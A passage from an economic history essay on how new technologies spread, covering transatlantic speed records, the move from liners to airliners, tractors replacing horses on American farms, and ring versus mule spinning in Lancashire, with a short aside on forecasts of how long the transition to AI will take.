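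Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern more strictly. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start fast to go far. By Grace's rough calculation, a missile had to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. The first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7 of 1957, reached around 10,000 knots and put the speed of delivering a weapon across the ocean about 500 years ahead of its trend. Grace points out that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted this. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, and the record was bound to jump when they reached intercontinental range.

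### Thirty-nine years from the record to the majority

The 1919 flight carried no paying passengers. Pan American's first transatlantic flights were in 1939, according to Gladden (2019), *Post Second World War trans-Atlantic travel for business and pleasure*, a history of how the British shipping line Cunard responded to the airlines. Pan American's flying boat had 36 seats, and the fare was comparable to that of Concorde, the supersonic airliner of the 1970s. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* dates the first flying-boat services to the mid-1930s, but very few people flew in either case. Ships carried 567,000 people between Europe and the United States in the year to June 1938, according to Papers Past's *Air Transit*, a wartime newspaper report.

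Those figures show that aircraft still had little to offer the ordinary passenger in 1938. It would be wrong to infer from this that the speed of crossing had not jumped, since it had done so in 1919.

Aircraft became useful to passengers in stages. From 1945, new airliners with pressurised cabins cut the journey to about 11 hours, with stops in Newfoundland and Ireland. The first landplane service carried 12 passengers that year, and 312,000 people crossed by air in 1950, according to Air & Space's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight*. Rich travellers already saved little by taking the ship. Time's *Cheaper by Air* reports that Cunard's new postwar first-class fare was only $15 below the air fare from New York to London.

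For other travellers, the choice depended on the value of their time. In a 1949 brochure quoted by Gladden, American Overseas Airlines acknowledged that flying cost more but argued that businesses would save money overall, because an employee on a ship was "simply an overhead cost". This is a threshold model in which, if flying hypothetically costs $100 more than sailing and saves four days, it is worthwhile for anyone whose time is worth more than $25 a day. A lower air fare brings in people whose time is worth less.

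The airlines agreed on a cheaper tourist class in 1952, and by 1964 air fares had dropped to 57 per cent of their 1946 level, while fares on Cunard's largest ships had roughly doubled. Air passengers outnumbered sea passengers for the first time in 1958, the year jets entered transatlantic service. Cheap seats probably mattered as much as jets. In the summer of 1958 about 68.5 per cent of air passengers on the route flew economy class, according to Papers Past's *North Atlantic Flights*, and air traffic was already 35 per cent higher than in the previous summer.

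Once passengers began to move from ships to aircraft, the change was rapid. The Last Ocean Liners, an online exhibition about passenger ships, reports that the airlines had almost two-thirds of the market within a year and that the ships' share fell below 5 per cent within a decade. The whole process was slow when measured from the 1919 flight, but most of the shift took place in the last quarter of that period.

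The shift to air travel was not at first visible in the number of people on ships, because many air passengers were new to transatlantic travel. Gladden finds that liners carried 25 per cent more people at the end of the 1950s than at the beginning, while the number of air passengers rose sixfold. In 1963, after a 10 per cent rise on the *Queen Mary* and *Queen Elizabeth*, Cunard believed that the battle between sea and air "has now stabilised itself". Time's *Shipping*, written a few years after the jets arrived, reports that other lines were also hopeful and expected more than a million passengers for the first time in five years.

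Cunard made much the same mistake as a forecaster who takes an old method's survival as proof that the new one has a limited advantage. Its ships were still popular partly because it had started selling the voyage as a holiday, under the slogan "Getting there is half the fun". Its chairman accepted in the late 1960s that "people who need transport will use the air". Demand for a holiday at sea did not show whether aircraft were a better way to reach New York.

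### Existing technologies in new settings

The economist Daniel Levinthal (1998) argues in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* that gradual technical progress can produce abrupt change. He borrows from evolutionary biology the concept of punctuated equilibrium, in which species stay much the same for long periods and then change in short bursts. He argues that the decisive event in technology is usually "speciation", meaning the application of an existing technology to a new use. Users there may want different qualities and have more money to spend, so the technology may develop into a new form. That form sometimes becomes good enough to spread to other uses and replace older methods.

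Levinthal's main example is wireless communication, from Heinrich Hertz's laboratory experiments to mobile telephones. In a later paper, *The Emergence of Emerging Technologies*, Adner and Levinthal extend the argument to the internet. They attribute its spectacular commercial success to people applying an existing technology in a new area, rather than to an isolated technical breakthrough.

The Atlantic cases fit this account fairly well. Telegraphs had been working on land for years before anyone ran a cable under the ocean. Aircraft had developed for other purposes, including war, and a bomber set the record in 1919. Both technologies had a long and fairly smooth history, but the record for crossing the Atlantic shows only when each arrived on that route.

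A technology can transform one use long before it reaches others. The telegraph, for example, took over urgent commercial news while it was still useless for ordinary letters.

Levinthal's theory has limits, however. It is mainly about commercial upheavals, and the 1919 flight did not cause one. An aircraft only had to fly far enough to break the record, but to replace the liner it also had to be cheap, comfortable and reliable, which took another four decades. Some discontinuities also came from new science rather than from an older technology moving to a new use. In 1987 physicists found a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, up from about 30 degrees the year before, and AI Impacts counts that as a discontinuity of 140 years.

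### Why single features jump more often than value

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of new science, with around 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight. Grace mentions several possible reasons for the size of the leap. Fission releases a kind of energy that no earlier explosive had used, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, so a bomb with less would not work at all. The Manhattan Project also spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

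That expense helps explain why AI Impacts found no clear drop in the cost of explosive power. Armies kept conventional explosives partly for this reason, and partly because most military tasks do not require destroying a city.

Engineers can often produce a jump in one feature by sacrificing others. In the First World War, the German army built the Paris Gun, which could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. But the shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. A measure of value would include the gun's drawbacks as well as its altitude, so we should expect it to jump less often than the altitude record.

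AI Impacts' survey is consistent with this. The group examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, including those it did not judge robust. The discontinuities were far more common in measures of a single product feature.

| Type of measure | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 4.6 | 81% |
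| Technical feature, such as the intensity of a light | 8 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Performance of a product, such as cotton ginned per worker | 6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

The first row differs strikingly from the others, but the survey was not designed to measure that difference. Grace warns that choosing trends because they looked likely to jump could also distort comparisons between types of measure. Outsiders may be better at spotting jumps in some kinds of trend than in others. Jumps in product features are also easier to find, because product features are easier to measure than most things.

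The sample is also less varied than you would expect from the number of trends. Four of the ten large, robust events (the two cables, the 1919 flight and the R-7) set speed records across the Atlantic. AI Impacts had expected a measure restricted to one ocean to be prone to jumps, because it leaves out technologies that work only over land or short distances. The group also notes that progress was smoother while shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband than later, when fewer people cared about the record. This is weak evidence that discontinuities are more common in things that nobody is trying hard to improve, which would be another reason to expect fewer of them in value.

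There is very little direct evidence about value. Only three of the 38 trends AI Impacts surveyed were value measures, and none of them had a discontinuity. Across the whole survey, 53 per cent of trends had at least one. If value measures had discontinuities at the same rate, there would be about a one in ten chance of finding none in three trends. For large, robust discontinuities, which AI Impacts found in 32 per cent of trends, the chance would be about one in three. These three trends were also unusually hard to measure, so AI Impacts may have missed discontinuities in them.

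The persistence of an older technology can partly substitute for this missing data. It is a poor guide to features, since mail steamers, liners and conventional explosives all survived enormous jumps in speed or power. It is a much better guide to value, but only for the people who kept the old method. In 1866 most letter writers decided that saving nine days was not worth a pound a word. We can infer that the telegraph was a poor bargain for them at that price, but not that it was a poor bargain for merchants, or for letter writers once the price had fallen to a fortieth of that.

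## Tractors and horses on American farms, 1910 to 1960

Manufacturers began selling gasoline tractors in 1902, yet in 1959 almost a third of American farms still had horses or mules. This case supports the forecaster's inference better than the cotton gin or the Atlantic crossings do. For most farmers the early tractor was little better than a team of horses, and they seem to have adopted tractors about as fast as the gains justified.

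White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* reports more than 24 million horses and mules on farms in 1910, or three to four per farm. According to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), the number peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell to about 3 million by 1960. Farmers owned about a million tractors in 1929. The total stayed near that level until the late 1930s, then climbed above 4.5 million by 1960.

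| Year | Animal power on farms (million horsepower) | Tractor power (million horsepower) | Tractors' share of power | Farms with a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 19.5 | Very little | – | – |
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% | 4% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% | 14% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% | 23% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% | 47% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% | 72% (in 1959) |

A working horse or mule supplied about one horsepower, so the animal power column also gives the approximate number of these animals in millions.

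Tractors appear to have spread much more slowly if we count farms than if we count horsepower. In 1940 fewer than a quarter of farms had a tractor, but tractors supplied almost two-thirds of the horsepower on farms. About four-fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules.

### Why farmers might have waited without any friction

Economists had usually concluded that farmers were too slow to buy tractors. Adjusted for inflation, the average tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s, yet farmers bought far more in the 1940s. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Manuelli and Seshadri ask whether well-informed farmers who had no trouble renting equipment would have waited just as long.

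In their model, farmers choose every year how much tractor power, horse power, labour and land will bring them the most profit. They can rent everything by the year, so nobody has to find the cash for a whole tractor or own enough land to keep one busy. The harvest depends on these inputs as follows:

output = A × power^0.38 × other labour^0.42 × land^0.20

A stands for general productivity, and each exponent is also the share of revenue that farmers spend on that input. Power comes from tractors with their drivers and horses with their handlers. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that the two sources are close but imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 5.46. If horse power became 10 per cent more expensive relative to tractor power, farmers would increase the ratio of tractor power to horse power by about 68 per cent. If the two were perfect substitutes, all farmers would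 switch as soon as tractor power became slightly cheaper than horse power, so diffusion would not be gradual.

Tractor prices alone are a misleading measure of what tractor power cost, because a tractor of 1950 was a much better machine than one of 1920. Manuelli and Seshadri used 1,345 observations of tractor models between 1920 and 1955 to estimate how much each feature added to the price of an otherwise similar tractor. Rubber tyres, for example, added about 18 per cent. They also estimate that average quality more than doubled over the period, while the quality a dollar could buy rose by about half.

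Farmers may put off buying a useful tractor if they expect a better one soon, because better models lower the resale price of older ones. Apart from fuel and repairs, the cost of using a tractor for a year is its price now minus the discounted value of what it will sell for next year. Suppose a tractor costs $1,000, will resell for $800, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. A year's use then costs $1,000 − $800/1.05, or about $238. If buyers expect better models to push the resale price down to $700, the cost rises to about $333.

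The price of a tractor of given quality fell steeply until the mid-1920s but changed little afterwards, so price cannot explain the surge in adoption after 1940. Manuelli and Seshadri attribute much of the surge to wages. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so higher wages made horses more expensive relative to tractors. Suppose a job takes ten hours of labour and $3 of other costs with horses, or four hours and $5 with a tractor. The horses are cheaper at a wage of 20 cents an hour ($5 against $5.80), but the same tractor is cheaper at 50 cents an hour ($7 against $8).

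Given the actual prices and wages, the model closely tracks the historical spread of tractors, including the slow start and the acceleration after 1940. Manuelli and Seshadri did not tune it to match farm employment or land prices, but its figures still correlate with the real ones, at 0.73 for employment and 0.67 for land prices. The model is less accurate on horses, which disappear faster in the model after 1940 than they really did.

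Manuelli and Seshadri then changed the inputs one at a time. When they held wages at the 1910 level, the model produced about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s. Holding tractor quality at its 1910 level produced far too few in every decade. But when they treated the 1910 tractor as equal to the 1960 one, farmers appeared slow to adopt it. They conclude that farmers waited partly because tractors were still improving, but mainly because horses remained worth using until wages rose.

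### Credit and the risk of falling prices

Clarke (1991), in *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, reached the opposite conclusion about the Corn Belt, the Midwestern states where corn was the main crop. She compared the costs of tractors and horses and estimated that nearly twice as many farmers there should have bought tractors in the 1920s as did. In her book *Regulation and the Revolution in United States Farm Productivity*, she attributes the shortfall to unstable crop prices and unattractive credit. A farmer who borrowed to buy a tractor might be unable to repay the loan if the price of corn fell before the harvest.

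The federal government changed both conditions in 1933 as part of the New Deal. It began lending to farmers against their crops on terms that set a minimum price, and it expanded cheap long-term credit. Clarke (1992), in *"Innovation" in U.S. Agriculture*, reports that in the 1920s only one farm loan in twelve ran for more than ten years, at effective interest rates of about 6 per cent. The federal land banks offered loans at 3.5 to 4 per cent over 30 to 40 years.

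The share of Corn Belt farmers with tractors rose from 25 to 40 per cent during the Depression. This is hard to explain by wages, because farm labour had just become much cheaper. Clarke's explanation fits the timing better, since adoption picked up when credit improved and price risk fell.

Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, doubts that credit was the main obstacle. Farmers in North and South Dakota were among the leading buyers of tractors in the 1920s, despite a collapse in wheat prices and very high rates of foreclosure. Roughly 80 per cent of Midwestern farms had a car by 1930, but only 25 per cent had a tractor. Ford and International Harvester, the two largest tractor makers of the 1920s, also offered financing. Some farmers probably could not borrow, but it is hard to see why credit would have stopped Corn Belt farmers in particular.

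### Tractors that could not cultivate corn

Gross argues that early tractors were unsuited to corn. Farmers have to weed between the rows while corn is growing, and the tractors of the early 1920s sat too low and had wheels in the wrong position to pass through without crushing it. An engineer's 1922 study estimated that such tractors could do 77 per cent of the field operations for common grains but only 38 per cent for row crops. A corn farmer who bought a tractor would still have needed four to six horses for the remaining jobs. Five or six horses could work the whole farm without a tractor, so buying one would have replaced only one or two horses.

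International Harvester solved the problem in 1925 with the Farmall, a tractor with high ground clearance and adjustable wheels that could plough, cultivate and harvest. The company's executives had voted to cut the project's funding in 1921, and it continued only because the president set aside a special fund. Ford had no similar project. A tractor suitable for corn was therefore slow to arrive partly because manufacturers invested so little in developing one.

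Gross tests the argument with data from about a thousand Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, each additional percentage point of farmland in wheat was associated with 0.4 points more growth in tractor ownership. A county with half its land in wheat would have gained about 20 points more than a county with none. Corn made no difference in those years. In the 1930s the pattern reversed and the corn counties caught up. The result holds after Gross accounts for farm size, local credit conditions and New Deal spending, so it is difficult to attribute the whole catch-up to the policies Clarke emphasises.

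The ages of the tractors support him too. In 1940 farmers in wheat counties were much more likely to own a tractor built before 1930, while those in corn counties were more likely to own one built after 1935. Corn farmers had apparently waited for a different machine, rather than taking longer to learn that the same one was useful.

This explains only part of the delay. Gross estimates that if tractors had spread as quickly in corn areas as in wheat areas, ownership in the Midwest would have been 25.7 per cent higher in 1930, raising the share of farms with a tractor from about 25 to 31 per cent. More than two-thirds of farms would still have had none, so on many farms where the early tractor could do most of the work, it must have offered only a small advantage or faced some other obstacle.

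### Larger farms and cheaper horses

Farm size was one such obstacle, but it was less fixed than the threshold model assumes. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that 10 per cent more cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor by about 8 per cent. But many tractor buyers also enlarged their farms. In a study of North and South Dakota, 44 per cent of buyers added land, an average of 139 acres. A historian who treats the farm sizes of the time as fixed will therefore underestimate how many farmers could have used a tractor profitably.

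Growth in farm size explains only about 8 per cent of the rise in tractor ownership between 1920 and 1960, measured in log odds. Cheaper tractors and fuel relative to wages explain another 22 per cent. Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of the rest to the passage of time, which covers both better tractors and the spread of information. Their estimate is consistent with the improvement in quality that Manuelli and Seshadri describe, but cannot separate it from farmers' gradual learning about tractors.

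Olmstead and Rhode also explain why the cost advantage of tractors looked small for so long. The number of horses could shrink only slowly, so falling demand lowered their price. The real price of a mature horse in 1925 was less than half its 1915 level. Feed also became cheaper. A horse needed about three acres of cropland a year, and farmers who gave up horses could use that land to grow crops for sale, which pushed down crop prices. Each tractor purchase therefore made horses slightly more attractive to other farmers.

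Suppose, using invented figures, that a year's farm power costs $300 with newly reared horses and $250 with a tractor. Owners who want to sell their existing horses will have to cut the price until a year's power from a team also costs about $250. A historian who compares the two methods at that point will find no difference in cost, even though the tractor has made power $50 cheaper.

Breeding is a better indication of what farmers thought of horses and tractors. Raising a colt makes sense only if the grown horse will sell for more than it cost to rear. When horse prices fell, breeders cut back sharply, and by the mid-1920s several major breeding states had less than a third as many licensed stallions as a decade earlier. The average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. In the mid-1920s horses still supplied most of the existing power on farms,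 but only about 15 to 30 per cent of the new capacity farmers added. Most new investment was already going to tractors when fewer than one farm in ten owned one.

Cars and trucks also helped lower horse prices. The number of horses kept off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, and the surplus made horses cheaper for farmers. Southern farmers had particularly good reason to keep their animals, because the price of horses in the East South Central states, which included Alabama and Mississippi, halved between 1920 and 1925, even though only 1.3 per cent of farms there had a tractor by 1925.

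Manuelli and Seshadri disagree with Olmstead and Rhode about how much horse prices mattered. When they hold the price of horses at its 1910 level, tractor adoption in their model hardly changes, because feeding and handling a horse cost much more than buying one. But this test changes only the price of horses, not the cost of feed, and Olmstead and Rhode argue that tractors made feed cheaper too.

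### What a good fit can show

Manuelli and Seshadri's model shows that the tractor's diffusion can be explained without friction, though friction may still have played a part. Some of the model's fit comes from how they built it. They chose its parameters to match the amounts of tractors and horses relative to output in 1910 and 1960, which ensured that the curve would start and end in about the right place. They estimated how easily tractors could replace horses from the yearly ratio of tractor power to horse power, which is close to what the model is meant to reproduce. They also adjusted productivity each year to match actual farm output.

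The model could still have got the path between 1910 and 1960 badly wrong, and it did get it wrong without changes in quality. But fitting a smooth curve with known endpoints is not a demanding test. A model with less improvement in tractors and more difficulty obtaining credit might have fitted the curve equally well.

The model's inputs may also hide some friction. Manuelli and Seshadri use five-year averages of prices and wages, which they acknowledge stand in for adjustment costs. The estimated ease of substitution could hide friction as well. If some farmers could not borrow, the whole farm sector would respond less to a change in the relative cost of horses, and tractors and horses would appear to be less perfect substitutes than they were. Gross's corn farmers would also lower the estimate, but because early tractors really were poor substitutes for their horses. National totals cannot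 show how many farmers went without a tractor because they had no use for one and how many because they could not get a loan.

The assumption that farmers could rent tractors is plausible. In studies from 1915 to 1922, at least 40 per cent of tractors did some work for hire, as reapers had earlier. Later improvements also spread rapidly, which suggests that buyers recognised better machines. Pneumatic tyres first became available for new tractors in 1932, and within six years 95 per cent of new American tractors had them. But the people who chose them were already buying a tractor, so their choices are weak evidence about farmers who could not afford one.

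Friction probably delayed some purchases, especially in the 1920s. The forecaster would still have been largely right to infer from that decade's slow sales that the tractor was not yet a great advance for most farms. Its value grew later, and White estimates that the United States would have been almost 10 per cent poorer in 1955 without it.

### Crude inventions and improving rivals

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Factors Affecting the Diffusion of Technology* (1972) that this pattern is common. Most inventions are crude and unreliable at first, and much of their economic value comes from a long series of improvements. Makers have to learn to build them well, and users have to learn to operate and repair them. A historian who counts the years from the first working model is therefore measuring both the time it took to finish the invention and the time people took to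 adopt it.

An engineer who was an early buyer of tractors recalled that without better air filters, his machines lost power and needed valve repairs within a year. Diesel locomotives also spread slowly. According to Manuelli and Seshadri, the first American one appeared in 1924, but railways adopted them widely only in the 1940s and 1950s, after the engines had improved and wages had risen.

Rosenberg also pointed out that users of an old method often improve it when a competitor appears, which delays the point at which switching makes sense. American breeders kept raising heavier and stronger draft horses until the early twentieth century, but after tractors arrived, horses remained competitive mainly by becoming cheaper.

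Slow diffusion is harder to interpret when the old method is also improving. The gap between the two methods then understates how much the new one has progressed, and users may see little reason to switch even when both are improving rapidly.

C. Knick Harley's *The Shift from Sailing Ships to Steamships, 1850–1890* (1971) explains a similar transition by the amount of coal that steamships burned. A steamship had to carry its fuel, so longer voyages left less room for cargo. A hypothetical ship that can carry 2,000 tons, travels 200 miles a day and burns 40 tons of coal a day would take 15 days to travel 3,000 miles. It would need 600 tons of coal, which leaves room for 1,400 tons of cargo. A voyage of 10,000 miles would take 50 days and 2,000 tons of coal, which leaves no room for cargo.

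If engineers halve the ship's coal consumption, it can carry 1,700 tons of cargo on the shorter voyage, a gain of about a fifth. On the longer voyage, its cargo rises from nothing to 1,000 tons. Ships could refuel on the way, but coal was expensive at distant ports because other ships, many of them sailing ships, had to bring it there.

Marine engines of the 1850s typically burned four pounds of coal or more per horsepower-hour. Compound engines, which used the same steam twice, cut this to about two pounds by the early 1870s, and triple-expansion engines cut it to about one and a half by 1890. As consumption fell, steam displaced sail on longer and longer routes. Steamships first took over much of the cargo trade with nearby Europe and the Mediterranean, and later the crossing of about 3,000 miles to New York. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, shortened the route to Bombay from more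 than 10,000 miles to about 6,000 and gave steam a further advantage. Sailing ships kept much of the bulk trade with Australia and California, voyages of 12,000 miles or more, into the 1880s.

A shipowner who still used sail on the route to California in 1880 may therefore have been making a sensible choice, like a corn farmer who kept horses in the early 1920s.

### From steam engines to AI

Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of industrial progress, used the history of steam engines and draft horses to argue in 2024 that the transition to AI will probably take decades. He noted that railways at first increased the number of horses, because goods that travelled long distances by train still needed horses for the last few miles to farms and houses. An American agricultural census of 1860 reported an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". Someone who measured the progress of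 steam by the number of horses it had replaced would have thought it had no effect.

Most of this evidence concerns gradual invention. Early steam engines could pump water from mines but were poor at turning wheels, so most mill owners had no reason to buy one until engineers improved them. Similarly, horses were still used for the last few miles because locomotives could not reach farmhouses and nobody yet sold a practical truck. Even if every owner had immediately adopted the best available machine, the transition would have taken decades.

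Crawford made the same comparison for AI when a reader complained that chatbots invented references and could not reliably format a bibliography. He likened them to the engines that could not produce rotary motion well. He said people would use AI for some tasks and not others while it improved and became suitable for more.

Slow adoption is a separate issue. Another reader suggested that firms would have to change their training, careers and industry structures before they benefited fully from AI, just as factories had to make complementary investments before they benefited from electric motors. These changes could take years even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. However, the steam engine's early faults and the last few miles of a railway journey are not evidence of how long the changes would take.

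The distinction affects how far the history applies to AI. If most of the delay came from slow invention, AI that helped engineers invent could shorten it a great deal. It would do less about delays from retraining staff and reorganising firms. Readers also objected that knowledge now spreads much faster than in the eighteenth century, and that AI might speed up innovation. Crawford accepted both as reasons the transition could be faster this time, but still expected it to take decades. One reader asked what would count as the end of the transition, and without an answer it is hard to say what a forecast of "decades" rules out.

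## Ring and mule spinning in Lancashire, 1880 to 1913

Before the First World War, Britain had the largest cotton industry in the world, most of it in Lancashire in north-west England. It was slower than any other major cotton industry to replace the spinning mule, invented by Samuel Crompton in 1779, with the newer ring frame. Economic historians have argued for decades over whether rings were barely better for British mills or whether mill owners failed to see a good opportunity. The records are much fuller than those for the cotton gin, so historians can estimate what the mills lost by keeping their mules.

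*Lancashire in Decline* (Sandberg, 1974) gives the number of ring and mule spindles. A spindle is the rotating rod that twists and collects one thread.

| | Ring spindles (millions) | Mule spindles (millions) | Rings' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1870 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 52% |
| United States, 1905 | 17.9 | 5.2 | 77% |
| Britain, 1907 | 8.3 | 43.7 | 16% |
| Britain, 1913 | 10.4 | 45.2 | 19% |

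By 1913 rings made up 87 per cent of American spindles, 54 per cent of German ones and 46 per cent of French ones.

### How the two machines differ

A mule twists and winds yarn in separate steps. Its spindles stand on a carriage that moves away from a set of rollers, stretching and twisting about five feet of yarn, and then returns while the yarn winds onto the spindles. A ring frame twists and winds continuously, because a small wire loop carries the yarn around each spindle. Leunig (2000), in *New Answers to Old Questions*, uses the standard estimate that one ring spindle produced as much coarse yarn as 1.45 mule spindles.

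Mule spinners needed strength and skill, partly because they had to mend broken threads while the carriage was moving. Mills employed well-paid men for this work and lower-paid women on the rings. Sandberg estimates that spinning labour in Britain cost about $1.65 a week for a hundred mule spindles and 50 cents for enough ring spindles to do the same work. In the United States, the labour cost $2.15 on mules and about 50 cents on rings, so American mills saved more on labour by switching.

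Rings strained the yarn more than mules did, so they needed longer, more expensive cotton fibres. A mule could spin the same yarn from fibres about 7 per cent shorter. The difference mattered most for fine yarn. Spinners measure fineness by count, the number of 840-yard lengths in a pound, and the British classed counts up to 40 as coarse.

Ring yarn was also more expensive to transport. Mule yarn came off the machine as a package of nothing but yarn, while ring yarn was wound on a wooden bobbin that weighed twice as much as the yarn. To deliver one pound of yarn, a mill had to send three pounds and get two pounds of bobbin back, which multiplied the transport cost by five. The problem was worst for weft, the yarn that a shuttle carries across the cloth. Warp, the lengthwise yarn, had to be rewound onto a large beam before weaving anyway, and the spinner could do this before sending it. American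 firms usually avoided the transport cost by spinning and weaving on one site, but most British firms did only one or the other.

### The charge against the mill owners

Few people blamed the owners while the industry was growing, but criticism hardened after exports collapsed between the wars. In a book published posthumously in 1933, the economist G. T. Jones argued that the Lancashire cotton industry had become no more efficient between 1885 and 1910, while the Massachusetts industry had improved considerably. Later historians, notably David Landes and Derek Aldcroft, treated the neglect of rings as a sign of general failure by British businessmen. Sandberg has since found that Jones joined two series of cloth prices incorrectly. The corrected figures show that Lancashire did improve, though more slowly than Massachusetts.

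The critics assumed that rings were much better than mules, so they took the slow diffusion as evidence that mill owners were incompetent. The forecaster assumes that the owners were competent and infers from the same slow diffusion that rings were only slightly better. We can't choose between these views without a separate estimate of how much the mills stood to gain from switching to rings.

### Sandberg's estimate of forgone profit

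In *American Rings and English Mules* (1969), Sandberg estimated forgone profit, the extra money a mill would have made with rings instead of mules at the wages and prices of the time. If it was close to zero or negative, the mill was right to keep its mules, but if it was large, friction or bad management must have held the owner back. Later participants in the debate mostly disagree about which costs to include in this calculation.

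Sandberg found that, for British warp yarn of count 40, rings saved about 1.5 cents a pound on costs other than cotton. But rings needed longer-fibred cotton, which cost about 2 cents a pound more, so a mill that chose them would have lost about half a cent a pound. Below count 28, rings did not raise the cost of cotton and were clearly cheaper. The break-even count was slightly below 40 for warp and in the low 40s for weft.

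Much as this predicts, British mills installed rings for many coarse yarns but for almost none with counts above the low 40s. The national wage list for ring spinners, agreed in 1912, stopped adjusting its rates at count 43, presumably because hardly anyone spun finer yarn on rings.

The calculation also explains why American mills chose rings. Labour savings there were 2.4 cents a pound at count 40 and about 3 cents at count 80, enough to pay for longer fibres. Between 1900 and 1914, rings made up 92 per cent of the new spindles in American mills. Sandberg's figures for France and Germany imply a break-even point slightly below the British one, and mills in those countries also bought few rings for counts above the mid-40s. Because British owners stopped buying rings at almost the same point as their French and German competitors, incompetence is an unlikely explanation for their choice.

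Some of Sandberg's inputs are shaky, however. He had to take the relationship between yarn fineness and labour from studies made in the 1930s and in 1949, though most of the machines in those studies dated from before 1914.

### Salter's rule for sunk capital

These estimates apply to a mill buying new machines, but most British mills already had working mules. The price of an existing mule is a sunk cost, which the owner cannot recover by scrapping the machine. Sandberg therefore uses the economist W. E. G. Salter's rule that an owner should keep an old machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one.

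Suppose, with invented figures, that spinning a pound of yarn costs the following amounts in cents.

| | Running cost | Cost of the machine | Full cost from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mules already in the mill | 10 | Already paid | 10 |
| New mules | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| New rings | 7 | 4 | 11 |

Rings are the better choice for a new mill because they spin yarn for 21 per cent less than new mules. The owner of an existing mule mill does better to keep the mules, since switching would raise the cost from 10 cents a pound to 11. This remains true even if competition from new ring mills drives the price of spinning down from 14 cents to 11. The owner would then earn only 1 cent a pound above running costs instead of 4, but would earn nothing by scrapping the mules.

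The owner should switch once the old mules wear out enough to cost more than 11 cents to run, or once better rings bring the full cost of a new machine below 10 cents. Until then, it can be entirely rational to keep mules in an old mill even if rings have a large advantage in a new one.

We can also express this decision as a return on investment. Suppose the rings cost 20 cents for each pound of yarn they can spin in a year, and that the 4 cents in the table consist of 2 cents for wear and 2 cents for interest at 10 per cent. Scrapping the mules saves 3 cents in running costs. Subtracting 2 cents for wear leaves 1 cent, a return of 5 per cent on the 20 cents invested, which is half the rate at which the owner would be borrowing.

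Sandberg made this calculation for real mills. Ring equipment cost about $1.80 a spindle. For yarn of count 10, each spindle saved 1.28 cents of labour a week, or 64 cents over a year of 50 working weeks. Subtracting 18 cents for wear, upkeep and obsolescence leaves 46 cents, a return of 26 per cent. For count 40 the return was 21 per cent. Leading Lancashire firms were paying their depositors only about 5 per cent, so the owners appear to have missed an excellent investment.

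But replacing the mules would have cost more than the price of the rings. Sandberg added the cost of closing the mill for four months, paying staff in the meantime, altering the building, buying extra machines to prepare the cotton, and writing off spare parts. These came to $1.82 a spindle, which doubled the investment and cut the return to between 10 and 12 per cent. That return assumed the mill ran at full capacity. British spinners often agreed to work short hours when demand fell, and at 75 per cent of capacity the return on the coarsest yarn dropped to about 8 per cent.

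The conclusion depends heavily on these extra costs, which Sandberg calls an educated guess. If they were half as large, the return at full capacity would have been about 17 per cent for count 10. He concludes that the owners may have been too cautious, but that any opportunity they missed cannot have been important enough to explain the industry's decline. Lancashire could have made up the difference by cutting spinners' wages by a few per cent.

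American mills scrapped working mules more readily than Lancashire mills did, although Sandberg calculates that the return on replacing them was about the same. He suspects that many American owners wanted to get rid of the mule spinners' unions, which led strikes. The mule's rapid disappearance in America therefore probably makes the ring's advantage as a machine look larger than it was.

### Lazonick and the separation of spinning from weaving

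Lazonick (1981), in *Factor Costs and the Diffusion of Ring Spinning in Britain*, argued that Sandberg's analysis had serious problems. Leunig summarises the corrections. In Sandberg's figures the labour saving from rings was about five times the extra transport cost, but in Lazonick's it exceeded that cost by less than 25 per cent. There was also a reasonable chance that the weaver would not return the expensive bobbins. Lazonick concluded that rings were usually worthwhile only for a firm that wove its own yarn.

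Lazonick also pointed out that the new automatic looms needed the stronger yarn that rings produced. A firm that both spun and wove could introduce the two machines together, while a spinner who bought rings could not control which looms customers used. His main example was Oldham, which had at least a quarter of Lancashire's spinning capacity. Its typical yarn, at count 32, was coarse enough for rings, yet mules made up 75 per cent of the capacity it added in the decade before the war.

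Lazonick agreed with Sandberg that managers responded accurately to the costs they faced, but he argued that the industry could have lowered those costs by organising itself differently. Ciliberto (2010), in *Were British Cotton Entrepreneurs Technologically Backward?*, therefore lists him with those who saw slow adoption as evidence of declining efficiency. Lazonick's argument shows a limitation of forgone profit as a measure, because each mill may lose nothing by keeping its mules, given what the other mills do, even if all of them together would gain from a change that none can make alone.

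### Evidence from machine orders

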